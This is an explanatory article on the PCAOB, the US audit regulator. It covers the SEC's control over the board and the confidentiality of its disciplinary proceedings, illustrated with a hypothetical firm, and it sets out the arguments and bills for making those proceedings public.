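# Closed disciplinary proceedings and political control at the PCAOB, the US audit regulator

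## What the PCAOB is and who controls it

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 to oversee the accounting firms that audit companies with publicly traded securities. In 2010 Congress also gave the board oversight of the auditors of broker-dealers, which are firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. The board writes auditing standards, inspects the firms' work and punishes firms and accountants who break the rules. It is legally a private nonprofit corporation, with five full-time board members and headquarters in Washington. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the securities markets, appoints those members, can dismiss them and must approve the board's budget.

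### Audits and the auditor's conflict of interest

A public company's managers prepare its financial statements, which regularly report what the company earned, owns and owes. Investors rely on these figures but have almost no way to check them, so the law requires the company to hire an outside accounting firm to audit them. The auditor tests a sample of transactions, asks banks and customers to confirm balances, looks at the company's internal controls, and then gives an opinion on whether the statements are fair. Federal law, in the U.S. Code, defines an audit as an examination by an "independent public accounting firm" for the purpose of expressing such an opinion. A clean opinion is not a guarantee, because auditors work from samples and a determined fraudster can deceive them.

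Auditors have difficulty staying independent because the companies they audit pay them, while the investors who depend on their opinions are not their customers. A partner who refuses to accept a flattering revenue figure may lose a client of twenty years. If the partner accepts it, the harm falls mostly on strangers, perhaps years later. Consulting worsens the conflict because a firm that also sells the client tax advice or computer systems may have more to lose than the audit fee. The registration rules that follow the U.S. Code's *Commission rules and enforcement* section therefore require a firm to disclose what each audit client paid it in the previous year for audits, for other accounting work and for everything else. Sarbanes-Oxley also barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and it moved the hiring of the auditor from managers to a committee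 of directors, though the company still pays the auditor.

Until 2002 the auditing profession largely policed itself. Its trade association, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, ran a system in which firms reviewed one another's work, and a Public Oversight Board attached to the institute monitored it. In December 2001 Enron, an energy trader that had hidden debts in off-the-books partnerships, went bankrupt. The Public Oversight Board's members resigned in January 2002 to protest an SEC plan for a new private overseer, and the board closed in March. WorldCom, a telephone company that had recorded billions of dollars of ordinary costs as investments, went bankrupt in July. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, had audited both Enron and WorldCom and had also earned large consulting fees from Enron. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in late July,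 giving auditors of US public companies their first regulator from outside the profession.

### The board's four jobs

The board's power in its other three jobs depends on registration. Only a registered firm may lawfully prepare or issue an audit report on a public company or broker-dealer, or take part in preparing one, so a firm that loses its registration can no longer do any of that work. The rule also covers foreign firms, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Bd* (2010), a case about whether the board's design was constitutional.

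The second job is setting standards for how firms conduct audits and how they manage hiring, promotion, supervision, professional ethics, and the choice of new clients.

The third is routine inspection, which requires no suspicion of wrongdoing. Under the U.S. Code's *Inspections of registered public accounting firms* section, the board inspects firms that regularly audit more than 100 public companies every year, and smaller firms at least every three years. Inspectors choose which audits to review, including audits that are the subject of a lawsuit, and assess the firm's quality-control system. The firm can respond to a draft report. The board then publishes part of the final version, but it must withhold criticisms of the quality-control system if the firm fixes the defects to the board's satisfaction within twelve months. A firm that disputes the findings can ask the SEC to review them,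 but it cannot challenge the SEC's decision in court.

An inspection can turn up poor work without leading to any punishment. If inspectors find something that may break the rules, the board can report it to the SEC and state regulators, and it can open an investigation. Unlike an inspection, an investigation is about a suspected violation. The suspicion can come from any source, including an inspection, a tip or a newspaper. The board can compel registered firms and their staff to testify and hand over their working papers, and it can suspend or expel those who refuse. It has much less power over the audited company. It can ask the company for documents, but if the company declines, the board has to ask the SEC for a subpoena.

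Discipline, the fourth job, begins when the board brings specific charges. The board must notify the respondent (the firm or person charged), allow a defense, and keep a record of the case. If it imposes a sanction, it must state in writing what the respondent did, which provision that violated, and why the sanction is justified. For ordinary negligence, the board can censure the respondent, require training, or impose a fine of up to $100,000 for a person and $2 million for a firm, per violation. It can suspend or revoke a firm's registration, or bar someone from working for any registered firm, only if the conduct was intentional, knowing or reckless, or if the negligence was repeated. In those cases the maximum fines rise to $750,000 for a person and $15 million for a firm. (These are the amounts in the U.S. Code; the SEC raises them for inflation.) Refusal to cooperate with an investigation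 is a separate ground for suspension or expulsion.

### A private corporation with government power

Congress set up the board as a nonprofit corporation with the powers of any nonprofit in the District of Columbia. Under the U.S. Code, it "shall not be an agency or establishment of the United States Government", and its employees are not federal employees. One practical benefit of this arrangement, which may have been a reason for it, is that the board can pay salaries comparable to those in the private sector and so recruit people who would otherwise work for the firms it inspects.

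Congress modeled the PCAOB on self-regulatory organizations such as the New York Stock Exchange, which discipline their own members under SEC supervision. But the government created the PCAOB and chooses its members, and any accounting firm that wants to audit public companies must submit to its authority. A willful violation of a board rule can be a federal crime, punishable by up to twenty years in prison. In the 2010 case, both sides accepted that the board is "part of the Government" for constitutional purposes, regardless of what its charter says, and the Supreme Court proceeded on that basis.

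The board is private for some purposes and public for others. By statute, its income is not public money, but the White House budget office has ruled that its spending is subject to sequestration, the automatic federal budget cuts that Congress enacted in 2011. The board therefore had to set aside 5.7% of its 2026 budget.

### How the SEC controls the board

The SEC appoints the PCAOB's five board members after consulting the chair of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury secretary, neither of whom has a veto. Exactly two members must be, or have been, certified public accountants. If one of those two is the chair, that person must have been out of practice for at least five years. Members may not hold another job, take money from accounting firms other than fixed retirement payments, or serve more than two terms.

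Board members serve staggered five-year terms, so one seat normally comes up each year. On paper, this protects the board, because a new majority at the SEC would have to wait about three years to appoint most of its members.

The protection depends, however, on members being able to finish their terms. Congress intended them to, and allowed the SEC to remove a member only after a hearing, and only for willfully breaking the law, willfully abusing the office, or failing without reasonable excuse to enforce the rules. These limits still appear in the U.S. Code's *Commission oversight of the Board* section, but the Supreme Court struck them down in 2010. The SEC can now dismiss any member at will, and can therefore replace the whole board at once.

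No standard or other rule of the board takes effect until the SEC approves it. The SEC must approve a proposal that it finds consistent with the securities laws, or necessary or appropriate in the public interest, which leaves it plenty of room for judgment. It can also strike out or add to rules already in force.

The SEC can also review the results of disciplinary cases, at the request of the sanctioned firm or person or on its own initiative. A request or an SEC decision to review normally suspends the sanction in the meantime. The SEC may reduce or cancel a sanction it considers excessive, or increase one it considers inadequate. The respondent can then go to a federal appeals court.

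The SEC's control over the board's budget extends beyond its yearly vote. The process for 2026 took about ten months, according to the SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026). The board described its plans in March 2025, the SEC replied with guidance, and the board sent a preliminary budget. After meetings between the two staffs, the SEC responded in November with a "passback" letter. The board then adopted a budget in December, and the SEC approved it in January 2026. SEC rules restrict spending outside the approved budget, and the SEC directed the board to keep holding quarterly meetings with SEC staff on policy initiatives and spending. The SEC also cut board members' pay in that budget, CFO Dive reported. The board adopted its 2027 budget in November 2026, Umesh (2026) reported in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, and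 the SEC has yet to approve it.

The SEC can by rule relieve the board of responsibility for enforcing any provision of the law, and after a hearing it can censure the board or restrict its activities. It also keeps its full authority to take action against auditors, so it can bring a case that the board has declined to bring.

The SEC has no routine say over individual PCAOB cases. The board must tell the SEC about any investigation that involves a possible breach of the securities laws, and must coordinate with the SEC's enforcement staff, but it does not need permission to inspect or charge a firm. The Supreme Court observed in 2010 that the board could take significant enforcement action largely on its own, but the same ruling weakened that freedom by allowing the SEC to dismiss board members at will. The President appoints the SEC's five commissioners with the Senate's consent and picks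 their chair, so a new administration can influence the board through the SEC without any new law.

### The accounting support fee

Most of the board's money comes from the accounting support fee, an annual levy on public companies and broker-dealers. Registered audit firms also pay registration and annual fees, but these cover only a small part of the board's costs. The total support fee may not exceed the board's approved budget minus what the audit firms paid in the previous year. For 2026 the fee was $306.0 million, of which public companies owed $280.3 million, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending* (2026).

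Each company's share of the total due from companies equals its share of their combined market value, averaged over the previous calendar year. A company with a thousandth of the combined value would have owed about $280,000 for 2026. Investment funds count at a tenth of their value, according to the PCAOB staff's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Companies generally owe nothing unless their market value is above $75 million, or $500 million for a fund. Broker-dealers pay according to their capital, with a threshold of $5 million.

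A company's auditor may not sign a clean opinion while the company's share of the fee is overdue, with a few exceptions, such as a pending dispute over the bill. A public company can hardly do without that opinion, so it pays. Because the fee is compulsory, a company cannot punish the board for a harsh inspection by taking its money elsewhere, as it could with an auditor. The board also has no financial motive to fine people, because Congress directed the proceeds of penalties to scholarships for accounting students.

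Most federal agencies need Congress to approve their funding every year, which gives legislators, and the industries that lobby them, a regular chance to put financial pressure on a regulator they dislike. The board is funded by the fee instead, and under the U.S. Code its budget does not go through the congressional procedures for authorizing or appropriating public funds. But the SEC must approve both the budget and the fee, so it can apply that pressure each year, while Congress would have to go through the slower process of changing the law.

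### Two disputes over this design

One dispute is about secrecy. The board holds its disciplinary hearings in private unless it finds good cause to open them and the parties consent, and the public ordinarily learns of a contested case only at the end. People have disagreed about this since the board's early years. Supporters argue that the need to protect firms from unproven accusations justifies the secrecy, while critics object that it leaves investors relying on auditors whom the board has already charged.

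The other dispute is about how much politics should influence the board's work. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair, defends close control. In *Statement on PCAOB 2026 Budget*, Atkins (2026) says the support fee "functions as a tax" and calls the SEC's oversight "a crucial check" on a body with considerable power over audit firms. The opposing worry is that board members, who can lose their jobs, pay and budget at the SEC's discretion, will inspect and punish firms only as vigorously as the current commissioners want.

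## How a disciplinary case stays closed until it is final

Four provisions of section 105 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (15 U.S.C. § 7215) keep the board's disciplinary cases secret. Congress made the investigators' files confidential, closed the hearings, and delayed the public announcement of a sanction until any stay has ended. It also provided that a request for SEC review is enough to start a stay. Together, these provisions can keep a case out of sight from the first inquiry until the SEC rules on an appeal, and the respondent largely decides whether the case goes that far.

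### Confidential files

Section 105(b)(5) makes everything the board prepares or receives in connection with an inspection or investigation, along with its internal deliberations, "confidential and privileged as an evidentiary matter". Because of the privilege, federal and state judges cannot order the board to hand over a document, as they could if it were only confidential. Shareholders who sue an auditor after a company collapses therefore cannot get the board's interview transcripts or its staff's analysis of what went wrong. They can probably still get the audit's working papers from the firm, because it made them for the audit and not for the board. The protection lasts until someone presents the material in a public proceeding or the board releases it under its disciplinary procedures.

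People can't get these records through the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, because Congress exempted the copies that federal agencies hold. The board thinks section 105 probably overrides state open-records laws too, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules Relating to Investigations and Adjudications* (2004). The board also pointed out there that a strictly literal reading would make investigations impossible, because a letter demanding documents from a firm is itself a document the board has prepared, so the board could never send it. Its rules therefore let staff disclose whatever a fair investigation requires. For example, they can show a witness a memo that someone else supplied.

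The board may share the file with other authorities without losing the privilege. The SEC can receive it in all circumstances. The Attorney General, state licensing authorities and certain other regulators can receive it when the board decides that this is necessary to protect investors or carry out the Act.

Inspection files have the same protection. A separate rule, in section 104, covers quality-control criticisms in inspection reports, which a firm can keep private by fixing the defects within twelve months. The firm has not been charged with anything at that stage. A disciplinary case, by contrast, stays closed after the charge whether or not the firm improves.

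### Closed hearings and delayed announcements

Section 105(c)(2) requires the parties' consent to open a hearing, even when there is good cause, so the respondent has a veto. Apparently no respondent has ever agreed to a public hearing, according to the New Civil Liberties Alliance's *Plaintiff-Appellant's Response to Defendant-Appellee's Motion to Govern Further Proceedings* (2025), a court filing by lawyers for an accountant suing the board. The hearing officer, who presides in place of the board members, sends the parties a written decision. Under the board's rules, the board publishes the decision at that stage only if the proceeding was public.

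Once the board imposes a sanction, section 105(d)(1) requires it to inform the SEC, the state or foreign authorities that license the accountant, and the public. Under subparagraph (C), only the announcement to the public has to wait until "any stay on the imposition of such sanction has been lifted". Under that wording, a state licensing board could know that the PCAOB has barred an accountant while the companies the accountant audits do not.

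Section 105(e) automatically stays, or suspends, a sanction during SEC review. A litigant who asks a court to stay a judgment usually has to show some prospect of winning the appeal, but a respondent before the SEC does not have to show anything. The SEC can lift the stay early, and Congress told it to create a fast procedure for deciding how long a stay should last in appropriate cases. Unless the SEC lifts the stay, a single application for review delays both the sanction and its publication. The PCAOB explains on its *Enforcement Actions* page that it publishes no opinion or order imposing a contested sanction until the SEC has lifted the stay or the opportunity for review has passed.

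### What outsiders can know when the board brings a charge

Suppose that Harlow Pike, an invented accounting firm with thirty public companies as clients, approved a software maker's revenue without reading its largest contracts. The board orders a formal investigation. The PCAOB's procedural rules, *Section 5. Investigations and Adjudications*, require the board to send that order to the SEC as soon as practicable if the matter may involve a breach of the securities laws. Harlow Pike knows about the investigation because it receives demands for papers and testimony. The software maker may find out if investigators ask it for documents. The board does not tell the other twenty-nine clients.

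Some months later the board charges the firm by serving an order that describes the conduct and names the standard the firm allegedly broke. The SEC can get the order and the whole file, but the public can see neither.

The audit committees of the firm's clients (the directors who hire and supervise the auditor) know what Harlow Pike chooses to tell them. The board's rules make investigation records confidential "in the hands of the Board", so the firm is free to talk about its own case, but it has little reason to. Audit committees of companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange are somewhat better placed, because the exchange requires them to obtain a yearly report from the auditor that covers material issues raised by official investigations of its audits. A careful committee can use that report to press for details, though what the report includes depends on the firm's view of what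 is material. Ordinary shareholders have no comparable right to ask.

What happens next depends mostly on Harlow Pike.

### If the firm settles

A firm can offer to settle as soon as it learns that the board may charge it, so a settlement can come before any formal case exists. The enforcement director passes the offer to the board with a recommendation, but an offer the director opposes goes to the board only if the firm insists. If the board accepts, the firm gives up its hearing and its right to go to court. By making the offer, the firm also gives up the right to argue later that the settlement talks biased the board, even if the board rejects the offer.

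The settlement takes effect when the board issues an order with its findings. The board then publishes the order, so investors, clients and audit committees learn of the charge and the punishment at the same time. According to the New Civil Liberties Alliance, the overwhelming majority of the board's enforcement matters have ended in settlements or in defaults, where the respondent fails to defend the case.

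The published order in a settled case may now omit the audit client's name, which investors would want to know. The board restricted the naming of clients in these cases in the second quarter of 2026, according to Gibson Dunn's *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update* (2026). A reader of the Harlow Pike order might learn that the firm had botched a software company's audit, but not which company it was. The board also dropped its "gag rule", which forbade settling parties to deny the findings in public.

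### If the firm fights and then accepts the decision

Suppose instead that Harlow Pike contests the charge. It has 20 days to answer, and the enforcement staff must let it inspect most of their investigative file within 14 days of the charge. At the hearing, the staff must prove the violation by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it more likely than not occurred. They may not advise the hearing officer on the decision.

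After the hearing ends, the two sides have up to 90 days to file their written arguments. The board expects a decision within 60 days after that, and the firm then has 30 days to ask the board to review it. If the firm does not ask, the board's secretary has another 20 days to declare the decision final. The process can therefore take 200 days even if everyone meets the deadlines, and longer if the hearing officer extends the time for written arguments. Cases about a refusal to cooperate with investigators have shorter deadlines.

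The case is still closed to the public on day 200. A final sanction does not take effect until the period for seeking SEC review has also run out, and the Securities Exchange Act gives a respondent 30 days to apply. Harlow Pike's clients could therefore wait nearly eight months after the hearing to learn that their auditor had lost. When the board announces the sanction, it must give the firm's name, the penalty and the reasons, but it need not release the transcript.

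### If the firm appeals

Harlow Pike can make its case last much longer by using both levels of appeal. The board members review the hearing officer's decision afresh and may change any part of it that the firm disputes. The written arguments take about 105 days on the standard schedule, and the rules set no deadline for the board's decision.

If the board fines Harlow Pike and bars the partner who ran the audit, the SEC and the licensing authorities are entitled to a report. The firm can then apply to the SEC for review, which stays the sanctions. During the stay, the firm does not have to pay the fine, the partner can keep running audits, and the clients' audit committees can reappoint the firm without knowing that the board has found against it. Section 105 sets no deadline for the SEC's review either.

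If the SEC upholds the sanction, the automatic stay ends and the board can publish the sanction. Harlow Pike may then appeal to a federal appeals court, but the stay covers only the SEC's review, so that last stage is normally public.

The SEC knows the most throughout, and it can end the secrecy early by lifting the stay. Clients and investors wait longest to learn of a case when the respondent is most determined to fight it. Even a firm that expects to lose has a reason to appeal, because the delay helps it whatever the SEC decides.

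### Cases that end without a sanction

Suppose, finally, that the hearing officer clears Harlow Pike and the board agrees. The board must inform the public only if it "imposes a disciplinary sanction", so it has nothing to announce, and the file stays confidential indefinitely. The New Civil Liberties Alliance describes such a case as "effectively sealed". If the SEC cancels a sanction on appeal, the board again has no sanction to announce, although an SEC opinion explaining the reversal could reveal the case.

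The rule protects the firm's reputation, as intended, but it also takes away one way for outsiders to judge the board. Thomson Reuters' *Enforcement Staff Supports Legislation to Make PCAOB Disciplinary Proceedings Public* notes that the public cannot find out whom the board has charged, what the disputes are about or whether its staff have won.

A respondent who goes to court can bring a closed case to public attention. The board charged an auditor with failing to cooperate with its investigation of an audit, and he sued as John Doe to stop the proceeding. In its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused to let him stay anonymous, and the D.C. Circuit affirmed in *Doe v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2026). Doe had argued that section 105 protected his identity. According to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Pseudonymity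 for Accountant Challenging Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Disciplinary Proceedings* (2026), the appeals judges read section 105 as protecting the documents in an investigation and the contents of a hearing, but not the name of the person charged. They contrasted it with the law on SEC whistleblowers, in which Congress expressly protected identities.

By that reasoning, a respondent's name and the existence of the case fall outside the confidentiality provision, so the provision may not stop the board from announcing that it has charged someone. The court did not decide this point, since it had to decide only whether Doe could sue under a pseudonym. It also left the opinion unpublished, which limits its weight as a precedent. The board has long maintained that it needs a change in the law before it can disclose such charges. Doty (2011) asked Congress for that change in *Statement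 of PCAOB Chairman James R. Doty*.

Doe's case also shows that the privilege can work against a respondent. His lawyers say that the board used the secrecy provisions to refuse him several kinds of documents for his lawsuit, and that the trial judge had largely upheld those refusals by August 2025.

### Sanctions and fines

A suspension from audit work expires on a fixed date, but a bar on a person or the revocation of a firm's registration lasts until the board agrees to lift it. The board may set a date after which the respondent can ask it to do so. A barred accountant may not share in the profits of a registered firm's audit work. Congress also prohibited barred people from taking accounting or financial management jobs at public companies and broker-dealers without the consent of the board or the SEC.

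Some sanctions are meant to correct problems at the firm. The board can require the firm to hire an independent monitor or a consultant to rewrite its policies, or to pay for an outside review of particular audits. It can also stop the firm from taking new audit clients for a time. In a settlement, the parties can agree on measures that are not in the rules.

The board reads the law as allowing it to punish even a single negligent act, but only with the lesser sanctions and lower fines. Inflation adjustments have raised both tiers of fines since 2002, and the SEC's *Inflation Adjustments to the Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025) lists the current maximum fines per violation.

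| Conduct | Respondent | Ceiling in the 2002 law | Current ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single act of negligence | Person | $100,000 | $174,109 |
| Single act of negligence | Firm | $2,000,000 | $3,482,201 |
| Intentional, knowing, reckless or repeatedly negligent | Person | $750,000 | $1,305,824 |
| Intentional, knowing, reckless or repeatedly negligent | Firm | $15,000,000 | $26,116,495 |

These ceilings are about 74% above the original ones and apply to violations after November 2, 2015. Lower amounts apply to older conduct. The SEC normally raises the figures every January but did not in 2026, because a lapse in federal funding the previous autumn had prevented the government from producing the October price index used in the calculation, according to the SEC's *No Adjustment to Civil Monetary Penalty Amounts* (2026).

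### How the SEC and FINRA handle the same stages

The board borrowed much of its procedure from the SEC, including its rules on settlement offers and hearing officers' decisions. Its rule on appointing a hearing officer came from the National Association of Securities Dealers, the predecessor of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates broker-dealers. Congress, however, required the board's hearings to be closed. Public hearings would have matched the SEC's long-standing practice, according to *PCAOB tries to make disciplinary hearings and related proceedings public*.

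When the SEC brings an administrative case against an auditor, it publishes the charges at the start. The hearing is public unless the commissioners order otherwise, and the administrative law judge's decision is public too. If the respondent appeals to the commissioners, the judge's sanction generally doesn't take effect during the appeal, much like a PCAOB sanction. But clients and investors can read the charges and the judge's findings in the meantime and decide whether to keep relying on the auditor. Harlow Pike's clients would have known about the charge on the first day if the SEC had brought the case.

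FINRA also publishes its complaints, with a notice that it has not yet proved the allegations, and it publishes decisions that are still under appeal. Under the Securities Exchange Act, an appeal to the SEC does not put a FINRA sanction on hold unless the SEC orders it. Congress wrote the opposite rule for the PCAOB, whose sanctions are on hold during an appeal unless the SEC orders otherwise. FINRA's own rules put fines and suspensions on hold during an appeal, but not bars or expulsions. A broker barred by FINRA therefore normally has to stop work during the appeal, while an accountant barred by the PCAOB can keep auditing companies that do not know about the bar.

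## The arguments for closed and for open proceedings

The dispute is mainly over whether disciplinary cases should be public once the board votes to charge someone. Accounting firms want a case to stay private until the SEC has dealt with any appeal, while reformers want it to be public from the day of the vote. The officials who have asked Congress to open disciplinary cases would still keep inspections and investigations closed, and would let the board close a hearing when it had a good reason.

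### The case for closed investigations

Part of the case for closed investigations comes from the failure of the system that Sarbanes-Oxley replaced. Until 2002, the Public Oversight Board monitored the accounting profession's self-regulation. According to *The Sarbanes Oxley Privilege for Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Materials*, a 2015 article by a lawyer named Morris, the board blamed its ineffectiveness partly on being unable to keep its files from people suing accounting firms. A partner who admitted to a reviewer that his team had skipped a test could have been giving evidence to people suing the firm, so he had good reason to admit as little as possible. This explanation was also convenient for the board, which had other weaknesses. It could not punish anyone, and the profession funded it.

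The SEC reached a similar conclusion in 2002 after its own study. It wrote that firms "may be less forthcoming" with a regulator if they expect their answers to reach private litigants or the public. It also warned that weak confidentiality could harm firms unfairly and hurt the shareholders of the companies they audit.

The PCAOB's early experience supports the argument, at least for inspections. The board reported in 2006 that firms had worked to fix defects in their quality control because doing so would keep the board's criticisms private.

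Deloitte, one of the four largest accounting firms, wrote to the SEC about the board's proposed procedures (Deloitte 2004). It said that Congress had let the board collect a wide range of information and had promised confidentiality in return. Auditors' working papers contain their clients' private business information, which many state laws protect. Deloitte therefore wanted everyone who received investigative material to sign a confidentiality agreement, and it wanted the board to tell a firm when it passed the firm's documents to another agency. The board refused to give such notice because it might undermine the other agency's investigation. Deloitte answered that the notice would reveal only that the agency had the documents.

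Reformers accept most of the arguments for closed proceedings. Claudius Modesti, then the board's enforcement director, made the fullest public case for open hearings in a speech to New York accountants. But in *The Need for Transparency in PCAOB Disciplinary Proceedings*, Modesti (2010) said that the record and the names should stay private when an investigation ends without charges.

The need for cooperation is a weaker argument for closed proceedings once the board has brought charges. By then the firm and the enforcement staff are opponents, and the staff have most of their evidence. But open hearings could still affect investigations, because material presented in a public proceeding loses its legal privilege. An accountant's answers to investigators could become an exhibit and then reach the lawyers suing the firm. Knowing this, the accountant might tell investigators less from the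 start.

Reformers can reply that the SEC's investigators face the same problem, since their evidence can also come out at a public hearing. Current law doesn't fully assure firms of confidentiality either. In 2014 a federal court in New Mexico concluded that the SEC, when it brings its own cases, may disclose material it received from the PCAOB. Morris argues that the court misread the law and put the board's whole oversight system at risk.

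### The case for closed hearings

The profession's main argument for closed hearings is about reputation, because an auditor's opinion is worth paying for only if investors trust the auditor. Barry Melancon, head of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), told a House subcommittee in 2012 that Congress had understood this. According to Thomson Reuters, he said that "publication of unproven charges may end an individual auditor's career" or a firm's existence. Deloitte had gone further in 2004, writing that merely starting a case could "make the continuation of operations practically impossible for certain registered firms".

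Audit firms have reason to fear that a public charge would drive clients away before the case is decided. Directors who keep a charged auditor will look careless if the charge proves true, but they risk little by switching. Some clients may therefore leave without considering the evidence, and they are unlikely to return if the firm wins two years later. After the Justice Department indicted Arthur Andersen for obstructing justice in March 2002, the firm lost many clients in the months before a jury convicted it. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but the firm had long since stopped auditing. A disciplinary charge over one audit would rarely damage a large firm as much as a criminal indictment during the Enron scandal damaged Andersen, though a small firm with a few public clients has more to fear.

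In reply, Daniel Goelzer, the board's acting chair in 2010, told Congress that the board brings a case "only after a thorough, nonpublic investigation" and after considering the potential respondent's arguments, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB Drafts Bill to Make Disciplinary Proceedings Public*. Modesti said that his staff generally warned people of the charges they might face and invited a written answer, which the board members read before they voted.

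In its 2004 letter, Deloitte asked the SEC to make that warning a right. The proposed rules left it to the enforcement staff's discretion, and the board wanted to be able to skip it in urgent cases or when a warning might harm another investigation. Six years later, Modesti still described the warning as the staff's general practice. The board members who approve a charge also hear the appeal against the hearing officer's decision. The SEC is the first body outside the board to review the case, and under the reformers' proposal the charge would have been public long before that review.

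Reformers also point out that auditors already face public charges from the SEC. Lynn Turner, a former SEC chief accountant, said in 2022 that the SEC's decision in the late 1980s to make its own cases public had brought "no negative consequences for investors and the public" (Ho, 2022, *SEC Chair Gensler Gives Ambiguous Response to Whether PCAOB Disciplinary Proceedings Should*). His answer does not address Melancon's concern about accountants whom a regulator charges in public and later clears.

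Another objection is that public charges would encourage lawsuits. A 1995 federal law generally requires shareholders who sue for securities fraud to state specific facts that strongly suggest intent or recklessness before they can demand documents from the defendant. A detailed PCAOB charge might give them those facts. A firm could then face an expensive lawsuit, and pressure to settle it, because of allegations that the board later fails to prove.

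Public charges probably would help plaintiffs, but some of those plaintiffs would have good claims. Investors have at most five years from a violation to sue for securities fraud, and a disciplinary case that stays closed through two levels of appeal may take up much of that time. Shareholders can learn that something has gone wrong without the board, because a company's collapse or a correction of its accounts is usually public. The board's settled orders already describe bad audits in public, although they may now leave out the client's name. The board could also leave the name out of new charges, which would make them less useful in court but also less useful to investors.

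### Goelzer's request to Congress

Goelzer had been the SEC's general counsel in the late 1980s, when the SEC made its own disciplinary cases against accountants public. At a board meeting on August 5, 2010, he directed the PCAOB's staff to prepare a request for Congress to make the board's cases public too. The three other members supported him, according to the PCAOB (2010). On August 24 he wrote to Congress and sent the leaders of the responsible committees a draft bill. Hamilton (2010) reported in *PCAOB Asks Congress to Make Disciplinary Proceedings Public* that under the draft, cases would become public once the board decided that the evidence justified a charge. Inspections would stay confidential, and the board could still close a case to the public where appropriate.

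Goelzer's first complaint was that closed cases keep investors and audit committees "in the dark about a respondent's alleged misconduct - no matter how serious", even after a hearing officer with no stake in the case has found that the violations occurred. His example was Gately & Associates, which issued 29 more audit reports on public companies before the charges against it became public.

Defenders of closed proceedings can answer that investors learn little from a charge until someone has tested it. That argument holds for the first months of a case, but it weakens once the hearing officer has ruled, and weakens further once the board has agreed. A possible compromise would be to open the case at the hearing officer's decision, when there is at least a finding to report. Goelzer proposed opening it when the charge is brought, as the SEC does.

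Goelzer's second complaint, in his statement to the board on the PCAOB's *Legislative Proposal on Public Enforcement Proceedings*, was that secrecy creates "a considerable incentive to litigate", because fighting a charge delays its publication. Modesti added that a firm can use the delay to dismiss its failures as "old news" when they come out. In 2022 William Ryan, the deputy enforcement director, was still telling the board's investor advisers that people who know they broke the rules have reason to "keep the matter quiet as long as possible" and stay in business, Thomson Reuters reported.

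The incentive is real, but it can't be decisive for most respondents, since the great majority of the board's cases end in settlement or default. Opening the cases would also give innocent respondents a reason to settle, a risk that reformers say little about. A firm facing months of public hearings might settle a weak charge to end the publicity, and would then have a finding on its record that the board might never have proved.

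Litigation also uses up staff time. Three cases against partners at major international firms had taken the enforcement staff more than 17,000 hours by September 2010, according to Modesti, and two were still going. That is more than eight years of full-time work for one person, not counting the original investigations, and companies pay for it through the accounting support fee. But some of the partners would surely have fought in public too, with their careers at stake, so secrecy must account for only some of those hours.

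Modesti also argued that other auditors cannot learn from a case they have never heard of, and that Congress and investors cannot judge an enforcement program whose contested cases they cannot see. The board can partly address the first problem by publishing general guidance on common failings without naming anyone, but it has no similar remedy for the second, especially for the cases it loses. Ryan wanted this to change, even though it would expose his own division, because he thought the public should hold the division to account when it brings a case and loses. An accountant who believes that the board brings excessive charges against people might agree with him.

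The reformers' favorite precedent is the SEC's own change of policy. Its old Rule 2(e) presumed that disciplinary cases against accountants and lawyers would be private. According to Goelzer, cases against the major firms often took many years as a result. Steven Harris, another board member in 2010, listed the SEC's reasons for reversing the presumption in a statement published by the PCAOB alongside Goelzer's. The SEC's reasons included that the law generally favors public proceedings, that private ones encourage delay, and that nearly all of its other cases, including those against brokers and investment advisers, were already public. It also held that the public and other auditors have a legitimate interest in learning promptly what led to a charge and what standards the regulator applied. Harris wanted the PCAOB to match the SEC and other federal bodies such as the Commodity Futures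 Trading Commission and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Unlike the SEC, which could change its own rule, the PCAOB needs an act of Congress to do so.

### Disagreements about facts and about fairness

Better evidence could settle several of these points. Melancon's warning is partly a prediction about how clients behave. Someone could test it by counting how many clients left, and how many later returned to, the auditors whom the SEC has charged in public since the late 1980s, especially those against whom it proved nothing. The claim that secrecy prolongs cases could be tested by comparing the SEC's cases against auditors before and after it changed Rule 2(e). Goelzer knew that history at first hand but gave no figures in his statement. It would be harder to test whether firms would tell investigators less if hearings were open, because nobody can easily count what witnesses leave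 out.

The most useful number would be the share of the board's charges that fail. The profession's fear of unproven charges would look well founded if hearing officers and board members dismissed a third of them, and exaggerated if they dismissed almost none. The law keeps dismissals secret, so outsiders on both sides have to argue without that number. The board could perhaps publish a yearly count of charges and dismissals without identifying anyone.

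Even with complete data, people would disagree about who should bear the risk while a case is pending. Closed proceedings may leave investors relying on an auditor who deserves to lose his license, while open proceedings may drive clients away from an auditor who did nothing wrong. Someone who thinks a regulator should never harm a person before proving its case will prefer closed proceedings even if charges rarely fail. Others will say that auditors accepted closer scrutiny when they took on work that the law reserves for them, and that shareholders never agreed to bear the risk of a bad audit without knowing about it.

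The two sides also differ over whether accountants deserve better treatment than other professionals. Brokers depend on their reputations too, and they face public charges. Melancon's argument would justify closing their cases as well, unless trust matters so much more in auditing that a charge does far greater harm there. Whether it does is also partly a factual question.

The reform bills would let the board, rather than the respondent, decide whether a proceeding is public. The board brings the charges and could use the threat of publicity to get a settlement. It might be fairer to let the hearing officer decide, or to allow a quick appeal to the SEC before a charge becomes public.

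### The bills since 2011

Senators Jack Reed, a Rhode Island Democrat, and Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the first Senate bill to make the PCAOB's disciplinary proceedings public in November 2011. Representative Lynn Westmoreland, a Georgia Republican, introduced a similar bill in the House, but neither became law. In January 2012 the PCAOB's internal oversight office repeated the board's case for public proceedings in a report to Mary Schapiro, then the SEC's chair, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB Pushes for Public Proceedings against Auditors*.

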